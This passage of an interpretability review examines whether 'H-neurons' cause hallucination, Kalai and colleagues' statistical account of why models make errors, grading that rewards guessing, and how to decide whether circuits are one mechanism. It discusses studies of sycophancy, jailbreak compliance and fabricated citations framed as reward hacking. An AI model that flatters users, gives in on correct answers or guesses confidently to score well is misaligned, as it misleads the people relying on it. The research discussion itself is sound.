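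The correlation result is incomplete because the diagnostic doesn't compare H-neurons with ordinary ones. Most neurons in this model may have a close match. Even then, the case for localization would hardly be stronger, because the H-neurons would still have substitutes.

Some of the overlap between datasets is real. TriviaQA gave ten neurons and BioASQ gave eight, with four in common, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 0.0002 on average. One of the shared neurons, number 4,146 in layer 16, appeared again in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest a partly shared core alongside neurons specific to each dataset, and propose silencing individual neurons next.

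Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, show how widespread the information is. They tested four models on medical questions and compared selected neurons with random ones from the same layer. The selected neurons had an advantage mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and it vanished by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on 500 random neurons scored 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe and 0.815 for a probe on the whole layer.

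This shows that the selection procedure cannot identify where false answers come from. A small set of neurons is enough for detection because the signal is so widespread that a small sample picks it up. H-neurons may still contribute to false answers, since a neuron can play a part even when others could substitute for it.

### Scaling the neurons from zero to three

To test whether H-neurons play a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of every H-neuron by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model was running. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activation. They then measured the model's "compliance rate" on four benchmarks.

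| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | The question has a false premise | The model answers without correcting it |
| FaithEval | A supplied text contradicts known facts | The model answers according to the text |
| Sycophancy | The user doubts a correct answer | The model changes it to a wrong one |
| Jailbreak | A prompt designed to get round safety training makes a harmful request | The model gives harmful information |

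Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant on all four, and suppressing them made the models less so.

Tripling the neurons' activations may not satisfy the matching condition, which requires the experimental activity to resemble the natural kind. Gao and colleagues show mathematically that scaling a neuron's activation by α scales its contribution by roughly α, because a single neuron makes up a tiny part of its layer's output. This doesn't establish whether the neurons ever contribute three times as much in normal use. A single neuron may well vary that much from one word to the next, but tripling the whole set at every word makes neurons that normally peak at different moments run high together. The results for α between 0 and 1 are easier to trust, since every setting there lies between zero and the neuron's own activity. A drop in compliance when researchers halve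 the activations is therefore better evidence than a rise when they triple them.

A bigger problem is that none of the four benchmarks measures what the neurons predict. Gao and colleagues selected the neurons for predicting false trivia answers, then measured how intervening on them changed compliance. Both results may be sound, but connecting them would take an experiment that scales the neurons and counts false answers to ordinary questions.

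### Whether silencing the neurons reduces false answers

Three groups have since run a version of that experiment. Cavus and colleagues measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions, with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Normal | H-neurons silenced | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

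If these neurons produce errors, the model should make fewer errors without them, yet silencing them lowered accuracy. If the model doesn't know the answers, silencing the neurons might turn false answers into refusals and leave accuracy unchanged, but there is no obvious reason for accuracy to fall. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, so it was highest when the neurons were left unchanged.

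Cavus and colleagues read the fall as support for Gao and colleagues. They reason that silencing the neurons had a statistically significant effect (*p* < 0.001 for trivia, 0.026 for the biomedical questions) and that silencing random neurons did not reproduce it. They attribute the effect's small size to their stricter labels and to the small number of neurons.

This reading seems too generous. The significance test compares silencing H-neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with silencing random neurons. On trivia, silencing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the supposed effect. At most, the experiment shows that H-neurons do something, but the effect is in the wrong direction to confirm that they cause false answers.

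Several explanations for the fall remain open:

- The rule for judging answers counted refusals as wrong. If silencing the neurons made the model decline more often, including on questions it would have got right, measured accuracy would drop. This would fit the idea that H-neurons promote answering.
- Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. Their set may therefore include neurons that are more active on *correct* answers, and silencing those could easily do harm.
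- Silencing may have damaged the model in general. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they name this as the most important check still to do.

Counting refusals separately would go a long way towards deciding between the first explanation and the other two.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Silencing the neurons changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them changed it by 0.06. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are diagnostic markers of hallucination, but that changing them is not sufficient to control it.

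Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering at selected neurons moved the outputs by 0.012, compared with 0.008 at random neurons. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero. After correction for multiple tests, the selected neurons had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, though some combinations had fewer than 50 false answers.

These null results are limited as evidence against Gao and colleagues because most of the questions offered a fixed set of answers, which gave the model little opportunity to decline. If H-neurons mainly affect whether a model answers or says it doesn't know, the effect would not show up on such questions. The missing experiment is to ask open questions that the model always gets wrong, silence the neurons, and count how many false answers become refusals.

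### One disposition, or a push towards agreeing

Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons encode a general disposition to comply, even when complying means saying something false. On this *over-compliance hypothesis*, a model invents an answer for much the same reason that it accepts a false premise, gives in to a user who doubts its answer, or helps with a harmful request. In each case it supplies what the user seems to want.

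The jailbreak result supports the hypothesis by suggesting that the neurons affect compliance. General damage could explain why a model fails to correct a premise or changes a right answer to a wrong one, but a damaged model is more likely to produce gibberish than a usable harmful answer. However, the jailbreak result doesn't bear on falsehood, since harmful instructions can be accurate. And in FaithEval, the prompt asks for an answer based on the supplied text, so following the text is arguably the right thing to do.

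All four benchmarks measure whether the model gives in, but none checks whether it also becomes more agreeable when agreement is *correct*. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows why this matters. Buchan presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", and computed a steering direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. On topics where the model normally agreed with both sides, a sign of sycophancy, steering against agreement reduced the agreement rate by 89%. It also reduced agreement with scientifically correct statements by 14%, from a similar starting point.

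Yet the model's activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts varied along largely separate directions, even though the steering direction affected both. A single intervention can therefore change two behaviours even if no single mechanism produces both.

The same test would work for H-neurons. Each benchmark needs a counterpart in which compliance is right: a true premise, an accurate document, a user who doubts a *wrong* answer, or a harmless request. Models already accept nearly all true premises, so amplifying the neurons could raise compliance only slightly, and silencing them would be more informative.

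If silencing the neurons also reduced correct agreement, that wouldn't entirely refute Gao and colleagues, because a tendency to agree is close to what they mean by compliance. But the neurons would explain false statements much less well, because they would contribute to true and false answers alike, and something else would have to determine which answers are false.

Work on sycophancy makes a single disposition seem even less likely. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguish three modes of sycophancy that are hard to tell apart by reading the text (a classifier got 57.8% right) but perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onward.

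The answer may also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares steering directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. The two directions were similar in a Gemma model (cosine similarity 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) but nearly unrelated in a Llama model (−0.11). In Llama, steering with the direction for the other behavior still had some effect, but much less than steering with the matching one. Gao and colleagues studied both families, so an effect common to their six models could come from quite different internal mechanisms.

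### Evidence for an origin in pre-training

Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers, unchanged, to the six assistants' base models. The classifiers still predicted false answers clearly better than chance, with scores above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the Mistral family.

The study then ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. A random set would average 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and somewhat above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. So instruction tuning changed the H-neurons much less than the average neuron in Mistral-Small, but only a little less in the Gemma and Llama models.

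This is decent evidence that the *predictive signal* exists before instruction tuning, but weaker evidence that the neurons' causal role in compliance does. A base model and its assistant were trained on mostly the same texts, so they lack mostly the same facts, and a neuron that responds to obscure subjects would predict errors in both. A neuron's role can also change even if its weights don't, because tuning changes what it receives from earlier layers and how later layers use its output. To trace the causal role to pre-training, researchers would have to scale the neurons in the base models too.

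### Neurons behind invented citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied a more careful version of the method to a different kind of falsehood, fabricated references. They had nine models produce 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory, and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) separately. Authors were usually the hardest to get right. When each prompt asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than about 13% of the time.

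Probes in Qwen2.5-32B detected errors well within a field, with scores from 0.812 to 0.922, but a probe trained on one field scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. This poor transfer is some evidence against a single signal for "this is false", but a probe trained on names may fail on years simply because names and years produce different activations. The fields also overlapped more in Mistral-Small-24B.

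Chen and colleagues selected neurons using a penalty that mixes absolute and squared weights, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This directly addresses the instability Cavus and colleagues found in H-neurons. Between 30 (DOI) and 224 (title) of the 1.77 million neurons remained. No neurons passed when the selection was run with shuffled labels.

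They then scaled each field's neurons and measured the percentage of references with that field correct.

| Field | Normal | Silenced | Random neurons silenced | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 47.4 | 38.1 |

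Compared with running the model normally, silencing the neurons clearly improved accuracy on titles and authors, barely changed it on DOIs, and lowered it on years and venues. Chen and colleagues get a more favourable result by comparing against the silencing of random neurons, which lowered accuracy in all five fields. By that comparison, silencing the chosen neurons did better in four fields and tied on venue. Their test across the fields gave *p* = 0.062, and with so few fields it could hardly have given a much smaller value.

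The random control result is puzzling. Silencing a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score on titles by 16.4 points, whereas random neurons had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so part of the drop may be noise, and a low control score makes the selected neurons look better than they are.

The amplification results are more consistent, since each of the five fields got worse at both strengths when its own neurons were amplified. Quadrupling also affected other fields. With the title neurons at four times their normal activity, author accuracy fell to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks like general damage to the model's recall. Quadrupling the DOI neurons had a more selective effect. DOIs got worse, while years rose from 48.5% to 57.7% and venues from 41.2% to 52.6%. The modest losses from doubling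 are probably the study's best evidence that these neurons contribute to errors, although each loss alone could be due to chance.

The citation results also show a limit of the over-compliance hypothesis. Chen and colleagues required every reference to contain all five fields, so the model complied equally with each. Compliance might explain why the model produced a reference instead of declining, but it can't explain why the title was right and the authors were wrong.

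### Verdicts on the separate claims

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons predicts false answers to factual questions. | Shown | Gao and colleagues found this in six models, with an exception for invented entities, and Cavus and colleagues replicated it. |
| The predictive signal exists before instruction tuning. | Shown | The classifiers work on base models without retraining. |
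| The neurons affect compliance. | Partly shown | Scaling changed all four benchmarks, but threefold activity may be unnatural, and correct compliance needs testing too. |
| Neurons for a citation field contribute to errors in that field. | Partly shown | Amplification hurt every field, but silencing helped only some, and the samples were small. |
| Silencing H-neurons reduces false answers to ordinary questions. | Not shown | Vaddi and Vaddi found no effect, and accuracy fell in the replication. |
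| False answers come from these particular neurons. | Not shown | The selection is unstable, and most of the neurons have close substitutes. |
| One disposition is behind false answers, sycophancy and harmful compliance. | Not shown | A general push towards agreeing could produce the same results. |

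## Choosing the level at which to explain

Even if someone showed that silencing H-neurons turns false answers into refusals, a critic could still say that the real explanation lies in how developers train and grade models. People usually describe such disputes as being about levels, but "level" has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "level"

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday in day-month format, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

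The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to analyse a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine's task is and why that task is appropriate. When the model answered "03-07", its task was to predict the text that would follow the question. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the machine uses. Perhaps the model found no date linked to the name and fell back on dates that are common in general, though nobody has traced this answer. The implementation level covers the matrix multiplications and the chips that run them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything formal about the implementation, but they don't know the algorithm.

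"Level" can also describe the relation between a whole and its parts. For Craver and colleagues, a mechanism's components are one level below the mechanism acting as a whole. Here the whole is the process that leads from the question to the date, and a component might be an attention head that carries the name to the last position. Levels in this sense exist only within a particular mechanism. The question and the date are neither above nor below the attention head, because they are the input and output of the process.

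Finally, a description can be coarse or fine. "The model gave a wrong date" and "the model gave 3 July" describe the same output, but the second is more detailed.

A description can be low-level in one of these senses and high-level in another. A list of the model's probabilities for every date of the year is very detailed, but it describes the result of the whole process and mentions no parts. "Some attention heads were active" mentions parts but gives little detail. An attention head also has its own task, algorithm and implementation, so moving from the whole to a part does not move down Marr's levels. *Levels* (Craver, 2015) lists more uses of the word, including levels of size, of processing and of whole sciences.

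People often call training incentives a "higher-level" explanation of false statements. This is reasonable in Marr's sense of levels, because a theory of what training optimizes is a theory of the task. But it is a mistake if "higher-level" refers to wholes and their parts, because the explanation is etiological, meaning that it cites earlier causes rather than parts.

### Why a well-trained base model should make errors

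The most developed explanation in terms of training is the statistical account that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), a revised version, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The account extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

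A model can easily avoid all errors by always saying "I don't know" or by only repeating true sentences from its training text. A proof that base models make errors therefore has to use the fact that pre-training makes them match the overall distribution of text, which these trivial models do not match.

The proof connects generating text to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid:

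1. Divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Assume that the training text contains no errors.
2. Set a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Let the language model take the quiz. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it.
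4. Compare its mistakes on the quiz with the errors it generates.

The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the quiz it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

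The factor of 2 arises because half the quiz is valid statements and half is errors. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. If the model rejects some valid statements, their probability in real text is twice their share of the quiz, and a calibrated model has to give at least that much probability to statements it rejects. Little of that probability can go to valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

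Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training text contains only 80 of them. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. One model gives each birthday it has seen a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over every possible date for the other 20 people. A second model only repeats the 80 birthdays it has seen.

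| | Guesses the unseen birthdays | Repeats seen birthdays only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of quiz wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Valid statements per error | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Miscalibration, δ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound on errors | 0.197 | Below 0 |
| Actual error rate | 0.199 | 0 |

Both models reject the 20 unseen birthdays, which are 10% of the quiz, but only the calibrated model has to make errors. Pre-training favours calibration because a model with nonzero δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down.

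### Facts that appear once

In practice nobody knows what share of facts the training text lacks. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next example will be new. They call this share the singleton rate, sr. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

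err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is the limit for a calibrated model and a very large number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million the bound is about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no useful bound.

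The model can be right about the birthdays that appear once. Their number only indicates how many others are missing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about the singleton rate, which it could do by memorizing every fact it has seen, even those it has seen only once.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay well below that share because miscalibration rose as well. When they deliberately increased miscalibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases. Both findings fit the theory, though these models are far simpler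 than a chatbot.

### Grading that rewards a guess

The bound applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because post-training could teach a model to decline to answer. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training to the way developers grade models.

As in their exam comparison, if a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess beats declining whenever its probability *q* of being right is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining. They propose telling the model that each error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of a guess is then

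*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would expect −0.6 from guessing, and one that is 80% sure would expect 0.2.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models of the time each answered every question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score under grading that deducts one point per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Developers who select models by accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes the models more reliable. This is good evidence that common grading penalizes caution, but weaker evidence that grading causes hallucination. Testing the causal claim would require training similar models under different grading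 rules and comparing them.

### Objections to the statistical account

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is needed to explain hallucination. Using Kalai and Vempala's original framework, they show that it is enough for a model to give probability to statements outside its training data, a simpler property they call innovation. Innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, and hallucination can't happen without it. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help unless the model also stops saying new things, as the model that repeats 80 birthdays does. Their result depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true. That is roughly right for birthdays but not for knowledge in general, since a model that has read that someone was born in Vienna can safely infer that they were born in Austria.

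Other theorists attribute errors to limited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, assume perfect data and a closed world in which every unseen claim counts as false. They compare the confidence a model gives to facts with the confidence it gives to non-facts, and prove that the more these differ, the more memory the model needs. A model that accepts every fact, and accepts each non-fact with probability ε, needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is 3 bits if it accepts one non-fact in 8 and 10 bits if it accepts one in 1,024. When memory is short, the optimal strategy under the usual training loss is to be confident about all the facts and some non-facts, rather than unsure about everything.

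*The Cost of Compression* (2026) similarly proves that a model with limited memory can fail on facts that were in its training data, and presents compression as one source of error rather than a complete theory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) treats these theories as complementary, which seems right because a model may lack some facts and have stored others badly. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored, which suggests a further source of error that neither missing data nor lost storage would explain.

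Kalai and colleagues themselves point out a case that the singleton rate doesn't explain. Publications are usually mentioned in several places, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to represent a list of titles.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticizes the statistical account for naming both inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for not declining without separating them empirically. It proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds of question, but an honest answer differs between them.

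Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, inevitably hallucinates because it models associations between words rather than the world and has no internal way to withhold an answer. As evidence they offer a "Licensing Oracle", an external checker that compares each claim with a formal body of knowledge and forces the model to decline if the claim fails.

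This evidence doesn't support their conclusion. An external checker would block false statements whatever caused them, just as a spellchecker corrects errors without showing whether the writer was ignorant or careless. Their claim about withholding answers also conflicts with the "can't answer" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kalai and colleagues don't attribute false statements to grading alone, since their bound implies that base models make errors before anyone grades an answer.

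### Whether a circuit would be a rival explanation

If researchers traced the complete circuit that produced "03-07", the bound would still hold, because it applies to any model that assigns probabilities to statements, whatever its architecture. For the same reason, it cannot identify a model's components. If a lookup table gave every statement the same probability as a neural network did, every term in the formula would have the same value for both, even though they have no parts in common. A mistake in the proof of the bound would also not change the researchers' findings about the circuit.

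The bound explains why we should expect base models to state some false birthdays. It doesn't explain which components produce a particular false birthday, or why the model said 3 July rather than 15 June. Explaining those would require knowing the circuit.

The two explanations can still inform each other. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues classify this as an error from a poor model rather than from missing facts. They then explain the error at Marr's algorithmic level: the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. Here the statistical explanation indicated what sort of fault to look for, and the fault was found in how the model represents the word.

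### Whether detailed causes leave nothing for coarse ones to do

A well-known argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim threatens this division of labour. He aimed it at the idea that thoughts cause bodily movements, but it applies to any coarse property that a more detailed state realizes. Take the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper because Karpathy's name was familiar to it:

1. The exact activations in the model, together with its parameters, were sufficient for the answer.
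2. Familiarity is not the same thing as that exact pattern of activations, because other patterns would also have amounted to familiarity.
3. An effect does not have two separate sufficient causes at the same time, except by coincidence, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at once.
4. This was no coincidence.

So familiarity seems not to have caused the answer. If the argument is sound, most explanations in terms of features are at best a convenient shorthand. But the argument may rule out too many causes. Voltages in a chip realize the activations, so by the same reasoning the activations would cause nothing either. The philosopher Ned Block raised this objection, though Jaegwon Kim denied that the argument extends that far.

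Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that training and circuits are competing causes, because its third step concerns causes that act at the same time. Training happens before the circuits act, so both can be causes of a false statement, just as a gunman's motive and the bullet's impact can both be causes of a death.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo replied with the example of a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at anything red. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient, but that doesn't mean its being red did nothing, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Yablo says a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, neither too detailed nor too coarse. "Scarlet" is too detailed because Sophie would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too coarse because she ignores blue. James Woodward defends a similar principle in terms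 of interventions. He argues that a good description of a cause includes the differences that would change the effect and leaves out those that wouldn't.

Suppose a model answers a question if the average activity of ten neurons is above 0.5, and otherwise declines. On one question the average is 0.62 and the model gives a false date. The ten exact values are too detailed an explanation of why it answered, since it would still have answered if they were shuffled among the neurons. "The question contained a name" is too coarse, since the model declines many questions with names. "The average was above 0.5" is a proportional explanation, because the model answers exactly when this is true.

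No level of detail is best for every question about the same answer. If the date depends on the individual values, the average is too coarse to explain why the model said 3 July rather than 15 June, and the explanation may need the exact values.

Proportionality helps us choose between explanations, but it is less clear that it determines what counts as a cause. The scarlet triangle did make Sophie peck. Similarly, a correct finding about individual neurons doesn't become false because a coarser description explains the answer better.

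### Why a whole does not act on its own parts

If a model's "decision" to answer means the whole process from question to answer, then the suppression of its "can't answer" features is one step in that decision, so the decision cannot have caused it. In the same way, a neuron's firing is one step in the worm's reversal.

In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) propose translating talk of top-down causation into talk of "mechanistically mediated effects", which combine ordinary causes at one level with relations between parts and wholes. On this view, a familiar name activates certain features, these suppress the "can't answer" features, and the suppression is part of the process of answering, without the whole process acting on its parts.

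Woodward disagrees and defends causation from higher to lower levels in *Downward Causation and Levels*. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, Bechtel (2016) keeps the earlier view but concedes that he and Craver had not specified well enough when a set of parts forms a higher-level mechanism.

The dispute matters for a claim such as "a deceptive disposition activates these neurons". If the disposition is a separate, earlier state, researchers can change it and check whether the neurons respond. If the disposition is just the activity of those neurons, it does not activate them, and a correlation between the two is no evidence of a causal link.

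### When two explanations compete

Two explanations compete only if they answer the same question at the same level, in the same sense of "level", so an explanation that cites a grading rule doesn't compete with one that cites a circuit. Missing data and compression are competing explanations for why a model got a particular fact wrong, and checking whether the fact was in the training text could rule out missing data. Two proposals about which neurons made a model answer instead of declining also compete, unless both sets turn out to belong to one larger mechanism.

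A single cause in training does not imply a single mechanism. Suppose three models each compute a level of doubt between 0 and 1 and, before some further training, decline to answer whenever it is above 0.5. After that training, each gives a false answer to a question on which its doubt is 0.7.

| Model | Cause in training | Change inside the model | Why it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grading gave no credit for declining | The threshold rose to 0.9 | 0.7 is below 0.9 |
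| B | Grading gave no credit for declining | A new component subtracts 0.3 when a name is famous | 0.4 is below 0.5 |
| C | The training text almost never contained "I don't know" | The threshold rose to 0.9 | 0.7 is below 0.9 |

The false statements of models A and B have the same cause in training but different mechanisms. Silencing the new component makes B decline to answer, while A has no such component. Both mechanisms could also arise in a single model, if a reward for guessing raised the threshold on some questions and added the component on others.

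Two models with the same mechanism don't necessarily have the same cause in training, either. A and C have the same mechanism, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes both decline. Giving credit for declining during training would have removed the pressure that raised A's threshold, but it would not have supplied the examples missing from C's training text. If C's developers read about A and changed only their grading rule, their next model could easily give the same false answer.

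## Deciding whether two circuits are one mechanism

The last example stipulated what happened inside models A and C, so we knew they had the same mechanism. With real models, researchers have to work this out. They might find one circuit using questions about athletes and another using questions about medicines, and then have to decide whether the two circuits are the same mechanism. Without a way to decide, the claim that a single mechanism produces false answers has no definite meaning, because nobody can say what would count as a second one.

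### Four criteria of sameness

| Criterion | Two circuits are one mechanism if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | they consist of the same attention heads and feed-forward layers | The same parts can do different jobs. |
| Same connections | the same components also feed into one another | A model may have several routes for the same information. |
| Same algorithm | they go through the same steps, whichever parts carry them out | The verdict depends on how finely someone describes the steps. |
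| Interchangeable states | an intermediate state copied from one works in the other | Two models may represent the same thing in different ways. |

Two circuits that give the same answers may still be different mechanisms, because they may use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the example of checking whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. A model can always get this right by sorting the list and comparing it with 1 to 10, or by checking for repeats, since ten numbers from that range with no repeats must include them all.

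The criteria can also give different answers about the same two circuits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that take four inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into two pairs. Both circuits output 1 if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither, and 0 otherwise.

- In the *comparing circuit*, B₁ records whether the first pair matches and B₂ whether the second does. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.
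- In the *copying circuit*, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂.

The connections differ, so by that criterion these are two mechanisms. But B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so D₁ and D₂ determine B₁ and B₂. The copying circuit therefore translates into the comparing circuit without loss, and someone who accepts such translations will count one mechanism.

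An engineer who wants to correct errors by changing one variable should treat these circuits as two mechanisms. For example, both output 0 given the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 0). Forcing B₁ to 0 changes the comparing circuit's output to 1, because the circuit now treats both pairs as mismatched. Forcing D₁ to 0 in the other circuit changes nothing, because its output depends only on D₂.

Sameness can also be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva built six solutions to the number task into small models, four that sort and two that look for repeats, and made 100 variants of each. Their test doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithms. It takes two models and makes a variant of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. After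 *n* rounds of two comparisons each, with the model's own variant closer in *s* of them, the score is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the two models share an algorithm, their own variants should be closer about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is near 1. If their own variants are always closer, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and looking for repeats. Ascending and descending sorting are therefore more alike than sorting and looking for repeats, but the score doesn't determine whether the two kinds of sorting are one mechanism.

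### How many explanations fit one small network

A single network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. They found 159 ways to match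 these algorithms to the network's neurons, and each algorithm had matches with a perfect score.

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the available evidence fits more than one value, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. Some of the circuits may differ only trivially. They did not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. The difference between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss because they calculate different intermediate results.

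The problem grew with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. This gives some hope that the problem is smaller in language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can check by trying every circuit in one.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict and control the network may not mind having several explanations. But several explanations are a problem for someone who claims that there is only one mechanism, because that is a claim about how many mechanisms there are.

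### Copying circuits that differ but do the same job

Researchers can extract many circuits from language models and compare what they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The words were random, and the researchers varied only how common they were, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. Their algorithm removes the connections in a model that make little difference to its output.

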